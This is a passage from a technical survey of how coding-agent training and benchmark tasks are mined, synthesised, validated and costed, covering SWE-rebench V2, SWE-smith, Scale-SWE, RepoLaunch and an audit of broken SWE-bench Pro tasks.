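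The KwaiKAT team's pipeline, described in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, replaces the issue text instead of adding hints to it. The new statement describes the problem based on the solution patch, lists requirements taken mainly from the test patch, and specifies the interfaces that a solution must respect. A further check removes statements that are still ambiguous or inconsistent. This ties the statement closely to the tests. For the scikit-learn task, for example, the statement could include the text of the warning. But if the tests are weak, requirements copied from them will be incomplete too. The agent also gets less practice with the confused, partial reports that real users write.

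### The same defects in a curated benchmark

SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 evaluation benchmark, already had remedies of this kind. Its creators selected the tasks carefully, and people helped add structured requirements and explicit interface specifications to the issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended the benchmark in February 2026, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

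The audit began with an automated filter that used the task instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for closer review. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each of these tasks several times. They had access to the repository and its environment, which helped them tell real gaps in the instructions from those a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and the resulting count was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

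OpenAI sorts the defects into four main groups. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the instructions don't mention. Underspecified instructions leave out whole requirements that the tests check. Some tests cover too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete work. Misleading instructions point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.

The largest disagreement concerned tests that cover too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Models seem to find weak tests harder to detect because a reviewer has to imagine wrong patches that would pass, whereas finding an overly strict test mostly requires comparing it with the instructions. Both figures may be too low, because the detailed reviews covered only tasks that the automated filter had flagged. The filter is less likely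 to flag a task with weak tests, since a wrong patch that passes looks like an ordinary success.

Models can pass some broken tasks. In the eight months before the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would reach only 72.6%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. By the engineers' count, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain part of this, but even the engineers' figure of 9.4% is too small to explain all of it. Some models must therefore have met requirements that the instructions omitted or contradicted, either by guessing well or by remembering the original code.

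OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write future benchmarks specifically for testing models. Training collections are too large even to review the way this audit did. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, and doing the same for V2's 32,079 tasks would take about 160,000.

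## Making tasks without an issue: commits, unlinked pull requests and inserted bugs

Requiring a linked issue excludes most of the material a pipeline could use. In the raw data Badertdinov and colleagues collected for SWE-rebench V2, it rules out about nine in ten pull requests with tests. Even linked issues are often poor problem statements, as the reviews of SWE-bench showed.

Some pipelines keep the developers' fix and tests and have a language model write the problem statement. Others also have a model write the tests, which would make another 21 million pull requests available from V2's raw data. SWE-smith doesn't need a past fix, because it inserts bugs into working code.

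### From a commit to a problem statement

For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues start from commits, which even projects without pull requests have. The method has five steps:

1. A search tool finds Python repositories with many commits, and the pipeline extracts each commit's code changes.
2. Simple rules and a language model pick out the commits with interesting changes.
3. The team works out how to build each project, partly by hand, by trying different versions of its dependencies.
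4. The pipeline runs the commit's tests on the code before and after the change. If the commit has no tests, it generates some that fail before the change and pass after it.
5. A language model reads the change and the fail-to-pass tests and writes a problem statement.

The last step is the back-translation. Jain and colleagues found that a model given only the code change often writes a generic statement that misses the point of the change. Suppose a commit to the invented date library adds these lines:

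`if day > days_in_month:`
`    raise ValueError("no such day")`

A model might summarise this as "Date validation should be improved", which is true but gives an agent little information. The failing test adds an input (30 February 2023), the old code's result (2 March) and the expected result (an error). Jain and colleagues noticed that human-written issues often contain failing tests and error traces, so they put the fail-to-pass tests into the model's prompt. They report that information from running the tests makes the statements more precise.

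This also matches the statement to the grading, so an agent is less likely to fix a different problem from the one the tests check. But it can't repair a weak test, and it may make the flaw harder for a reviewer to spot, because the statement and the test agree.

The person or model writing the task statement should see the test, but the agent shouldn't receive the test as its statement. Yang and colleagues trained two models on SWE-smith tasks, one with model-written issues as the statements and the other with the source code and log of a failing test. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the first model tried to reproduce the bug in 379 runs and the second in 127. The second model had always received a ready-made reproduction during training, so it had little reason to learn to write one.

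### Pull requests without an issue

A pull request usually has a title and a description, which could serve as the problem statement. Chen and colleagues used them this way for 90,571 tasks from 2025, about 11% of SWE-Universe. This option takes the least work, but the description may reveal the solution. SWE-Universe's detector for sham grading scripts doesn't catch this because it doesn't examine the descriptions.

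A leaked solution doesn't make the reward wrong, because the tests still check the patch. But the agent no longer has to find the faulty code, which is a skill trained models need to practice. Yang and colleagues found that 53% of their 32-billion-parameter model's failures on SWE-bench Verified were runs that hit a limit on cost or steps. The model often got stuck while searching for the relevant code or trying to reproduce the bug.

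For the V2 tasks without an issue, Badertdinov and colleagues have a model write the problem statement from the pull request description and the patch. (They say in the introduction that the descriptions themselves serve as problem statements, but their account of the pipeline and the published prompt show that a model rewrites them.) The statement may not mention file names, line numbers, or function or variable names, and it may not include code or describe an algorithm. A later step filters out statements that still seem to reveal the solution.

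The rewritten text still follows the format of a pull request description. It has a short section that explains the root cause in conceptual terms and another on the fix or expected behaviour. A user who reports a bug rarely knows its cause, so these tasks give the agent part of the diagnosis.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a collection of 100,000 Python tasks from about 5,200 repositories. Gemini 3 Pro writes a new problem statement for each task, replacing the pull request description. The researchers chose this model because it revealed less of the solution and gave more consistent results in their experiments.

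The model has to write like a user who has just run into the bug. It describes the symptom and the expected behaviour, and adds a short script that triggers the bug. The script may not contain assertions, because they would make it look like a test. The model may not mention file paths, internal function names or line numbers unless the pull request description mentions them. Before submitting, the model rereads its draft and removes any file names or explanations that break these rules.

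The exception for names in the description may let the statement reveal where the fix is, because the developer who wrote the description already knew. When a pull request's description is empty or vague, the model is told to use the code change to "hallucinate the likely error message". The model works in the project's container and could run its script to see the real message, but the listed steps don't require this. An agent that runs the script may therefore see a different error from the one in the statement.

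The table shows the three approaches applied to an invented pull request in the date library. The pull request adds an error called `InvalidDayError`, and its test expects that error.

| Approach | Invented problem statement | Gives away the fix? | Names the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Universe: original description | "`parse_date` now compares the day with `days_in_month` and raises `InvalidDayError`." | Yes | Yes |
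| SWE-rebench V2: rewritten description | "The library accepts impossible dates because it doesn't check the length of the month. It should reject them." | The cause only | No |
| Scale-SWE: new bug report | "`parse("2023-02-30")` returns 2 March. I expected an `InvalidDayError`." | No | Yes |

The V2 rules against leaks are so strict that the rewritten description can omit a name the tests require. The model that rewrites the description isn't given the tests, and the rules would forbid it from including the name anyway. An interface hint could supply the missing name.

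Zhao and colleagues give their model the tests for this reason. They want the statement to specify any new function or class that the tests use, but not how to implement it. This can conflict with the instruction to avoid internal names, so the model has to judge which names an agent needs. In the example this is easy, because a user of the library would see the error's name. It is harder when a test calls an internal function that users wouldn't know about.

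### Tests that a model writes after seeing the fix

Scale-SWE uses the developers' fail-to-pass tests where they exist. For other pull requests, an agent working in the project's finished container reads the code change and writes two to ten tests, depending on how complicated the change is. It then runs them on the versions of the repository before and after the pull request, and rewrites any test that doesn't fail on the old version and pass on the new one.

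The agent may not call a new function directly and must test it through the public functions that use it. If a test crashes on the old code with an import error, the agent must start again. Under this rule, the attrs task would need a test that checks the effect of `to_bool` without importing it. A solution that used a different function name could then pass.

Running the tests on both versions doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong patch, and evidence from a related use suggests that many wouldn't. Jain and colleagues also had models write tests to choose the best of several attempts at a task. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests helped distinguish the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many failed even on the correct solution.

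Those models had to write tests without seeing the fix, which is harder. Scale-SWE's two runs would also have removed tests that didn't reproduce the bug or that failed on the correct solution. They would have kept a test that reproduces the bug but also accepts a careless fix. Seeing the developers' solution may even encourage the agent to test only the cases that solution handles.

Four senior PhD students checked 100 random Scale-SWE tasks and judged 94 to be valid, with a correct environment, sound tests and a suitable problem statement. With a sample of this size, the true share of defective tasks could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, or 3,000 to 12,000 tasks. The result looks much better than that of OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench, but the two audits probably applied very different standards.

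### Breaking code that works

The methods described so far all start with a past change and need an environment that suits it. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues instead build one environment for the current version of a project and then create hundreds of bugs in that version. This kept the cost of the whole collection to about $1,360 and its storage to 295 gigabytes.

Yang and colleagues began with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and kept those with at least 1,000 stars, excluding SWE-bench's repositories. They used an agent to install each project and run its tests. A person then reviewed the agent's commands, and the project qualified if more than 80% of its tests passed. They gave up on 17 projects at this stage and finished with 128.

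Write $W$ for the working code and $\beta$ for a patch that inserts a bug. The agent starts from $W+\beta$, and the fail-to-pass list contains the tests that the bug breaks:

$$F = \{t : s(t, W) = \text{pass and } s(t, W+\beta) = \text{fail}\}$$

The pipeline discards the candidate if $F$ is empty or if the bug makes the test suite run for more than two minutes. The solution patch undoes $\beta$. There is no test patch, because the project already has the tests.

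The agent can therefore run the whole suite, see which tests fail and follow the errors to the bug. This makes the bug easier to find than in a typical mined task, where the agent doesn't have the fail-to-pass tests.

SWE-smith's bugs also occur only in code that the existing tests cover, so its tasks probably overrepresent the well-tested parts of each project. Real bugs often survive because no test covers them, which is why developers add a test when they fix one.

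Yang and colleagues create bugs in five ways:

- **Asking for a bug.** A language model, mainly OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a working function and rewrites it with a subtle logical error. The prompt includes three random suggestions from a longer list, such as shifting a loop boundary by one. The model has to be told not to add comments about the bug, since it otherwise tends to mark the spot.
- **Asking for a new implementation.** The pipeline deletes the body of a function but keeps its name, inputs and documentation. The model sees the rest of the file and tries to write a correct version. Nobody asks for a bug, so any error is the model's own mistake. In the date library, it might forget leap years.
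- **Editing the syntax tree.** A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, such as functions, loops and conditions. A script applies one or more of 13 random changes to the tree and turns the result back into code. Removing the condition `if day > days_in_month` along with the line below it would make the library accept 30 February again. This needs no language model. The script skips very simple functions, where a change would be uninteresting.
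- **Combining bugs.** The pipeline merges several bugs from the same file, or from different files in the same part of the project. It uses only bugs that have already broken a test on their own.
- **Reversing a pull request.** A model receives an old pull request and the current version of each file it changed, and rewrites the files as if the change had never happened. This usually brings back a bug that the developers once fixed, or removes a feature they added.

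Git can reverse a patch without a language model, but this failed for most pull requests. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of them in the sqlfluff project and found that most of the changes were still in the code. But later edits had moved the surrounding lines, so Git could no longer find where to apply the reversed patch.

To check the model's reversals, they tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django and succeeded with 92. In 84 of these, the reversal broke exactly the same tests as in the original task. In the other 8, it broke only some of them, because the project had since removed the rest. The method can also use pull requests that have no issue and didn't change any tests, since a model writes the issue and the project's current tests grade the solution.

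The table shows how often each method produced a bug that broke at least one test. The last two columns give medians.

| Method | Share that breaks a test | Tasks | Tests broken | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 15 | 11 |
| Asking for a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 4 | 3 |
| Editing the syntax tree | 40.2% | 15,641 | 7 | 5 |
| Asking for a new implementation | 35.0% | 4,173 | 4 | 24 |
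| Reversing a pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 3 | 14 |

The 96.9% for combined bugs isn't comparable with the other figures, because each of the bugs being combined had already broken a test. With the other methods, a candidate can fail either because no test covers the changed code or because the change doesn't introduce a bug. The second reason is clearest when a model is asked for a new implementation, because the pipeline has to discard any correct function it writes.

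Once a bug has broken a test, a language model writes a GitHub-style issue that includes code to reproduce the bug. The model receives the bug patch, the source code of one randomly chosen failing test and the output of the test run. R2E-Gym's back-translation is similar, but it gives the model the change that fixed the problem instead of the change that caused it.

### Whether these tasks teach as well as real ones

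Three teams have compared training on such tasks with training on real tasks or tasks closer to real ones. All three used rejection-sampling fine-tuning and tested their models on SWE-bench Verified. In the table, the teacher is the model whose successful trajectories the base model was trained on.

| Comparison | Base model | Teacher | Trajectories for each model | Resolve rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
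| Real or model-written statements, by Jain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, probably 32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 | 28.0% and 27.8% |
| Four kinds of bug, by Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 507 | 5.7% to 9.2% |
| Four kinds of issue text, by Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 259 | 6.4% to 7.8% |
| SWE-Gym, SWE-smith or Scale-SWE, by Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not equalised | 54.8%, 54.6% and 64.0% |

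The R2E-Gym result looks like a tie, since 0.2 percentage points is one task out of 500. But a benchmark of this size can't detect small differences. If a model's true resolve rate is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{500}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for their difference would extend about 5.6 points in each direction. Both models attempted the same tasks, which should narrow the interval, but training results vary slightly from run to run, which widens it. The result makes a large disadvantage for model-written statements unlikely, though a disadvantage of two or three points would still fit the data.

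Jain and colleagues are also unclear about what the experiment varied. In their main discussion, they describe a comparison of real and synthetic problem statements, but in a caption they credit the synthetic result to generated issues and test cases. If both the problem statements and the tests changed, the near tie would also be evidence for model-written tests.

Yang and colleagues tested issue text more directly, using 600 tasks from reversed pull requests and changing only the issue text. Training on model-written issues gave a resolve rate of 7.7% (reported error 1.5 points), and training on the original issues gave 7.8% (1.8 points). Using a failing test as the issue text gave 7.3%, and using a fixed template gave 6.4%. All four error ranges overlap, so the scores don't establish a ranking.

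The models' behaviour is more informative than their scores in this experiment, because the 7B model's scores were too low to show much effect. Besides the drop in attempts to reproduce bugs, the teacher's trajectories for the fixed template contained 31% fewer distinct actions than those for model-written issues, so poor statements made the training examples more alike.

To compare bug types, the team trained a separate model on 1,000 tasks of each type. They left out combined bugs, which make up a fifth of the collection.

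| Kind of bug | Successful teacher trajectories | Resolve rate after training on 507 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pull request | 557 | 9.2% (± 1.7) |
| New implementation | 507 | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| Edited syntax tree | 745 | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| Requested bug | 802 | 5.7% (± 1.5) |

The top three are too close to rank, which favors the syntax-tree method because it costs almost nothing. Requested bugs did worse, and their range falls just short of that of reversed pull requests. If the reported errors are standard errors, though, the 3.5-point gap is only about 1.5 times its own standard error, so it could be due to chance. Requested bugs are the largest group in SWE-smith, at 36% of tasks.

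The requested bugs may have been too easy, since the teacher solved them most often, but another of the team's experiments makes this explanation less convincing. They trained four models on 500 trajectories each, with average difficulty rising from 2 to 8 on a scale where easy tasks count as 1 and hard ones as 9. The resolve rates were 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. The kind of mistake may matter more than the difficulty. A three-line bug that a model planted on request could require less exploration than a missing feature spread over several functions.

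The experiment compares four ways of making artificial tasks and includes no mined tasks. Even the tasks made by reversing a pull request have a model-written issue, visible failing tests and the project's current code around them. The most realistic of the four methods came first, but by an insignificant margin.

Comparisons between whole collections address the main question more directly, but they change many things at once. When Yang and colleagues trained a 32B model on 500 trajectories from random SWE-smith tasks, it resolved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified. They report that this was 8.2 points higher than with SWE-Gym and 0.7 points higher than with R2E-Gym, using about the same number of trajectories. They also chose similar teacher models, but their model worked through a different agent program, which can change a score considerably.

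When Zhao and colleagues used the same teacher, base model, agent program and training method for all three collections in their comparison, SWE-smith's lead over SWE-Gym disappeared. SWE-Gym scored 54.8% and SWE-smith 54.6%. They describe SWE-smith as slightly inferior despite its much larger size, and conclude that real data are inherently more effective than synthetic data on a massive scale.

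A difference of one task can't support that conclusion. But SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks had no visible advantage over SWE-Gym's 2,438 in this comparison, which is surprising because SWE-smith also covers 128 repositories and SWE-Gym only 11. Either each artificial task was less useful for training, or something else limited both models. That limit may well be the number of trajectories, but the team doesn't state how many each model was trained on.

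Scale-SWE's lead of more than 9 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead isn't evidence that human-written issues are better, because a model wrote Scale-SWE's problem statements, and an agent wrote the tests where the developers had written none. Scale-SWE also has real code changes from about 5,200 repositories and a training set of 71,498 trajectories, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

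Real changes may help because they contain more kinds of bugs. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 sort the tasks in several collections into ten categories taken from BugPilot, a 2025 project on generating complex bugs. SWE-smith consisted largely of logic errors, such as a wrong condition. It had few cases where two parts of a program are inconsistent about a function's inputs or where stored information gets out of date. One would expect this from methods that mostly edit one function at a time. Scale-SWE's tasks were spread more evenly over the categories.

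A direct test would compare a model trained on mined tasks with one trained on inserted bugs, using equal numbers of trajectories from the same repositories. SWE-bench Verified's problem statements are too tidy to show whether a model trained on model-written reports can handle muddled ones, so the test would also need a benchmark with messier statements.

All of these experiments trained models only on successful attempts, so they can't show how much the flaws in such tasks would harm reinforcement learning.

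## Yield and cost of a usable task

A pipeline's yield is the share of candidates entering a stage that leave it as usable tasks. Yield depends heavily on which candidates the denominator includes. SWE-rebench V2 kept 0.11% of the pull requests in its raw data, 4% of those with both tests and a linked issue, and 5.5% of those that reached the setup stage.

### The funnels

The table shows how many candidates remain after each stage. The last rows come from a multi-language evaluation benchmark that Li and colleagues built with RepoLaunch. The benchmark is much smaller than the training collections, but it has the most detailed record of where candidates were eliminated.

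| Pipeline | Candidates left | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues | Pull requests with a linked issue | about 450,000 | – |
| | Pass the filters | about 153,400 | 34% |
| | Pass validation | 21,336 | 14% |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | All pull requests | 29,511,758 | – |
| | Change tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| | Also have a linked issue | 805,598 | 9.4% |
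| | Repository meets the thresholds | 583,809 | 72% |
| | Have a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7.1% |
| | Issue judged clear | 33,049 | 80% |
| | Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |
| SWE-Universe, by Chen and colleagues | All pull requests | about 33.3 million | – |
| | Pass the filters | about 1 million | 3% |
| | Accepted environment | 717,122 | 75.9% |
| Scale-SWE, by Zhao and colleagues | Merged pull requests | about 6 million | – |
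| | Judged suitable by a model | about 1 million | 17% |
| | Pass validation | about 100,000 | 10% |
| RepoLaunch, six languages, by Li and colleagues | Issues with a pull request | 8,100 | – |
| | Description judged reliable | 3,320 | 41% |
| | Project builds | 2,698 | 81% |
| | Test results can be extracted | 2,418 | 90% |
| | Have a fail-to-pass test | 1,077 | 45% |

SWE-Universe also has 90,571 tasks from pull requests without an issue, which bring its total to 807,693. The table omits SWE-Gym because Pan and colleagues tried to build environments for only 11 of their 358 repositories, so its published counts don't cover the same set of candidates at every stage.

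V2 and SWE-Universe start from pools of similar size, and about 3% of each pool passes the initial filters for tests and issues. The twentyfold difference in their final yields therefore comes almost entirely from the later steps of installing projects and running tests.

Scale-SWE's early filters work differently because its agents can write missing tests and problem statements. Zhao and colleagues started with about 23,000 Python repositories and used a language model to read each README. The model rejected tutorials, lists of links, thin wrappers around online services, and projects that train neural networks or need a GPU. A second filter, also using a language model, removed pull requests that changed only documentation, formatting or a single default value. Both filters save setup work, but because of the first, agents trained on the collection see little machine-learning code.

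### Why one pipeline keeps 7% and another 76%

V2 makes one setup attempt per repository, so a failure removes every candidate from that repository at once. Only 4,006 of its 21,692 repositories, or 18.5%, produced a task with a fail-to-pass test. Those repositories produced 10.3 such tasks each, while the average repository entered the stage with 26.9 candidates. If the successful repositories were of average size, about 38% of their candidates passed validation. The 7.1% is the product of the two rates:

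$$0.185 \times 0.38 \approx 0.071$$

RepoLaunch sets up each task separately and otherwise resembles V2. It uses the developers' tests and looks for individual tests that fail, or don't run, before the fix and pass after it. It built 81% of the projects and kept 32% of the candidates it tried to build. If V2 had set up 81% of its repositories and still kept 38% of the candidates from those repositories, it would have kept 31% overall, almost the same as RepoLaunch. This suggests that failed setups account for a factor of about four in the gap between V2 and SWE-Universe.

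The remaining factor of about 2.4 probably has more to do with tests. Many pull requests change tests without providing one that fails on the old code. A developer may add tests for a function that already works, or update them after reorganising the code. To check whether their system was losing valid tests, Li and colleagues ran it on benchmark tasks known to have fail-to-pass tests. It kept 91.5% of these tasks at the last stage, compared with 45% of the new GitHub candidates. They conclude that many of the new pull requests have no fail-to-pass test.

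SWE-Universe can keep some of these pull requests because its building agent can write a new test. The agent can also retry when a script fails, and the script needs to show only one difference between the buggy and fixed versions.

The RepoLaunch figures allow a rough estimate of how many of SWE-Universe's accepted tasks depend on a test written by the agent. After correcting the 45% for the 8.5% of valid tasks that the system misses, about 49% of candidates have a usable developer-written test. If the same were true of SWE-Universe's candidates, more than a third of its accepted tasks would depend on an agent-written test. The true share could be much smaller, since the two samples differ and SWE-Universe had already removed pull requests without test changes.

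Scale-SWE's agents also write tests, but it kept only about 10% of the pull requests that its models judged suitable, probably because of how it shares environments. It builds at most ten environments per repository and tests every other pull request in the nearest one. If the tests fail there, it discards the pull request without trying to repair the environment. Each additional candidate therefore takes little work to try, and the average repository still contributes 19 tasks.

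The first SWE-rebench kept 14% of its candidates at validation, twice the share SWE-rebench V2 kept, despite having stricter rules about test results. It handled only Python. It also set up each version of a project separately, so one failed setup eliminated fewer tasks.

Yield also varies by programming language, only partly because some languages are harder to install. The next table breaks down RepoLaunch's results by language. The last column gives the number of setups the pipeline attempts for each task it keeps.

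| Language | Builds | Results extracted | Has fail-to-pass test | Setups per kept task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 72% | 95% | 67% | 2.2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 89% | 92% | 54% | 2.3 |
| Java | 78% | 94% | 43% | 3.2 |
| C# | 92% | 95% | 36% | 3.2 |
| Rust | 72% | 81% | 50% | 3.4 |
| C and C++ | 82% | 86% | 36% | 3.9 |
| Windows tasks, several languages | 71% | 80% | 36% | 5.0 |

C# projects built successfully most often, but Go needed fewer setups per task because two thirds of its working candidates had a fail-to-pass test. Chen and colleagues also found the most tasks per repository in Go, about 22 compared with 15 overall, and think strong testing conventions may be the reason.

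V2 shows a similar pattern, with yields of about 4.6% for Python and 6.3% for Go. The repository filters left about 152,000 Python candidates and 104,000 Go candidates, and the final collection has roughly 6,900 Python tasks and 6,600 Go tasks. Both yields are approximate because the published counts for individual languages add up to more than the funnel's total.

### What a task in V2 cost

The cost per usable task includes the money and computing time spent on candidates that failed:

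$$\text{cost per usable task} = \frac{C_{\text{setup}} + C_{\text{validation}} + C_{\text{screening}}}{N_{\text{kept}}}$$

Badertdinov and colleagues publish enough figures to work this out for V2, at least approximately.

In the setup stage, the agent ran once in each of 21,692 repositories. An average run took 24.67 turns and read about 214,000 tokens. At typical commercial prices, an average run costs $0.0873 and the whole stage about $1,900, or 6 cents per kept task.

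**Validation.** The pipeline built 583,809 images at an average of 2.71 minutes each:

$$\frac{583{,}809 \times 2.71}{60} \approx 26{,}400 \text{ job-hours}$$

A job-hour is one build job running for an hour. The pipeline used an average of about 0.8 job-hours, or 49 minutes, for each of the 32,079 tasks it kept. A single image takes less than three minutes to build, but the pipeline built 18 images per kept task.

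The team gives no cost for screening, in which three models judged each of 41,349 issues, for a total of about 124,000 calls. The setup agent made about 535,000 calls for $1,900. If a screening call cost about the same as a setup call, screening would add around $440, or just over a cent per kept task.

The dollar cost per task depends on the price of a job-hour, which the team doesn't state. Setup and validation together cost about 14 cents per task if a job-hour costs 10 cents, and 88 cents if it costs $1. Computing time is the larger part of the cost in both cases.

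These figures exclude test time because the 2.71 minutes cover only the build. V2 runs each project's full suite, and the 33,049 tasks that passed the issue filter had to give the same results in three validation runs, each of which ran the suite once before the fix and once after. If an average suite took five minutes, those runs alone would add about 16,500 job-hours. The figures also exclude salaries for the people who designed and maintained the pipeline.

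The number of builds equals the number of candidates, which suggests that the pipeline built an image for every candidate, even where the repository's recipe was useless. If so, and if those repositories had an average number of candidates, about four fifths of the build time produced nothing.

Building one snapshot per repository first, and continuing only if its tests run, would reduce the work to about 125,000 builds, or 0.18 job-hours per kept task, on the same assumptions. This approach would sometimes reject a repository whose recipe fails on the chosen snapshot but works on others.

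V2's additional 120,000 tasks, built from pull requests without an issue, cost less to produce because they reuse existing recipes and need only a problem statement and validation.

Model-written statements are also less reliable. Badertdinov and colleagues measured how often they give away the solution by having a model write statements for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro and comparing them with the benchmark's own descriptions. A model judge rated 77% clean. The other 23% revealed some detail of the implementation, including 2.4% that explicitly gave away the solution. A user who wanted only clean statements would therefore pay about 30% more per task, plus the cost of finding the bad ones.

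### Labour, model fees and storage

The other projects report different kinds of cost, so they can't each be given a single price in the table. The SWE-smith figures come from Yang and colleagues. A dash means the cost is zero, negligible or not reported.

| Collection | Human work | Model fees | Computing time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, by Pan and colleagues | about 200 hours | – | 10,000 core-hours | 6 TB |
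| SWE-smith, by Yang and colleagues | about 20 hours | about $1,360 | – | 295 GB |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | – | about $1,900 for setup | about 26,400 job-hours for builds | 26.36 TiB |
| RepoLaunch benchmark, by Li and colleagues | – | about $5,600, estimated | – | – |

SWE-Gym's 200 hours of manual setup average out to five minutes per task, but 18 hours per repository. At that rate, setting up V2's 3,617 repositories by hand would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Automation therefore saves the most when a collection needs many repositories. A team that wanted thousands of tasks from a dozen projects could reasonably do the setup by hand.

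SWE-smith has the lowest cost per task because hundreds of tasks share each installed project. Fees are less than 3 cents per task, and each repository takes about nine minutes of human work.

RepoLaunch is at the expensive end of the range. Li and colleagues report an average of about $1.70 in model fees per attempted task. They kept 1,077 tasks from 3,320 attempts, so each kept task cost about $5.20, nearly 90 times V2's setup cost. A RepoLaunch attempt costs about 19 times as much as a V2 run, and RepoLaunch needs 3.1 attempts per kept task. V2 needs only 0.7 runs per kept task because one recipe can serve many tasks.

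RepoLaunch costs the most per attempt on C and C++ projects because they use many different build tools and dependencies. Projects that need only one command, such as `go test -v`, cost about $0.15. About a third of these still ran into build or test errors, so fixed rules could not simply replace the agent. Li and colleagues found no good way to identify the easy cases in advance.

The choice of model makes an even larger difference. Shi and colleagues tested four setup agents with three models on the benchmark Multi-Docker-Eval and reported the average fee per attempt. Dividing that fee by the success rate gives the cost of one correct environment. In the table, SWE-Builder is the setup agent from SWE-Factory, and MEnvAgent adapts environments it has already built for other projects.

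| Setup agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | $0.32 | $0.95 | $18.27 |
| SWE-Builder | $0.09 | $0.34 | $4.46 |
| MEnvAgent | $0.16 | $0.68 | $2.11 |
| SpecBuild | $0.16 | $0.54 | $5.34 |

With SpecBuild, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 31%, but each correct environment cost 34 times as much with GPT-5.5. A team with millions of Python candidates would do better with the cheaper model, because it can replace a failed candidate with another. The expensive model makes more sense for a rare language, where there may be no other repositories to replace the ones that fail. It may also save machine time, since SpecBuild took an average of 21 minutes per task with GPT-5.5 and 28 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

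Teams can reduce computing costs without changing the model. For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues kept local copies of popular packages so that thousands of builds didn't have to download them again, and held temporary files in memory to avoid slow disk access. Chen and colleagues ran each SWE-Universe build on its own rented cloud machine, which let them run very large numbers of builds at once. The RepoLaunch experiments ran on six machines for 30 days, and Li and colleagues say limited computing resources kept their collection small.

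### Whether more setup attempts would pay

V2 makes only one attempt per repository, and more attempts could improve its results. Badertdinov and colleagues' test on 103 benchmark tasks can be used to estimate what those attempts would cost.

The next table estimates the runs and fees for 100 repositories at $0.0873 per run, using the success rates of Qwen3-Coder-480B with a 32,000-token context. It assumes the pipeline retries only the repositories where earlier attempts failed. Runs and fees after the first row are upper limits because some repositories succeed partway through a group of attempts.

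| Attempts | Runs | Model fees | Repositories gained | Fees per repository gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | $8.73 | 25.8 | $0.34 |
| Second and third | 148 | $12.96 | 16.6 | $0.78 |
| Fourth and fifth | 115 | $10.06 | 7.6 | $1.32 |
| Sixth to tenth | 250 | $21.83 | 8.8 | $2.48 |

Returns fall quickly because the remaining repositories are harder. But V2 repositories with at least one validated task averaged eight tasks each in the final collection. If the repositories gained later were equally productive, the sixth to tenth attempts would cost only about 31 cents in fees per kept task.

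Once build time is counted, more attempts are worthwhile only with a quick early test of each recipe. If the pipeline built every candidate after each new attempt, the last five attempts would take about 4.3 job-hours per kept task, five times V2's average. Testing each recipe on a single snapshot first would reduce this to about 0.3 job-hours, less than half the average.

The benchmark probably overstates how much extra attempts help. People had already installed all 103 of its projects, whereas some of V2's failed repositories may need a private package or have no usable tests, which more attempts would not fix. If later attempts gained only a tenth as many repositories as in the table, the last group would cost about $3.10 per task in fees. This is still below RepoLaunch's $5.20, but build time would also rise.

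Shi and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they ran five copies of their basic agent in parallel. The success rate rose only from 22.2% to 24.8%, while the fee per task rose from 1.4 to 5.8 cents. The difference comes from the selection rule. The V2 test counts a repository as a success if any attempt produces the right environment, whereas Shi and colleagues use the environment from the first agent to declare its work finished, even if a slower agent has a better one.

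A mining pipeline has the developers' fix, so it can check each environment by running the tests before and after applying that fix. It could then keep the recipe that produces the most fail-to-pass tests, or the most passing tests overall, instead of taking the first result. This wouldn't guarantee a complete environment, but it would reject attempts in which the tests don't run at all.

Variety among attempts also helps. SpecBuild, which varies its starting points and prepares repairs, reached a 30.8% success rate at a lower cost than the five identical agents. For V2, trying a different snapshot of the repository might be more useful than repeating the same installation.

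### The cost of using the tasks

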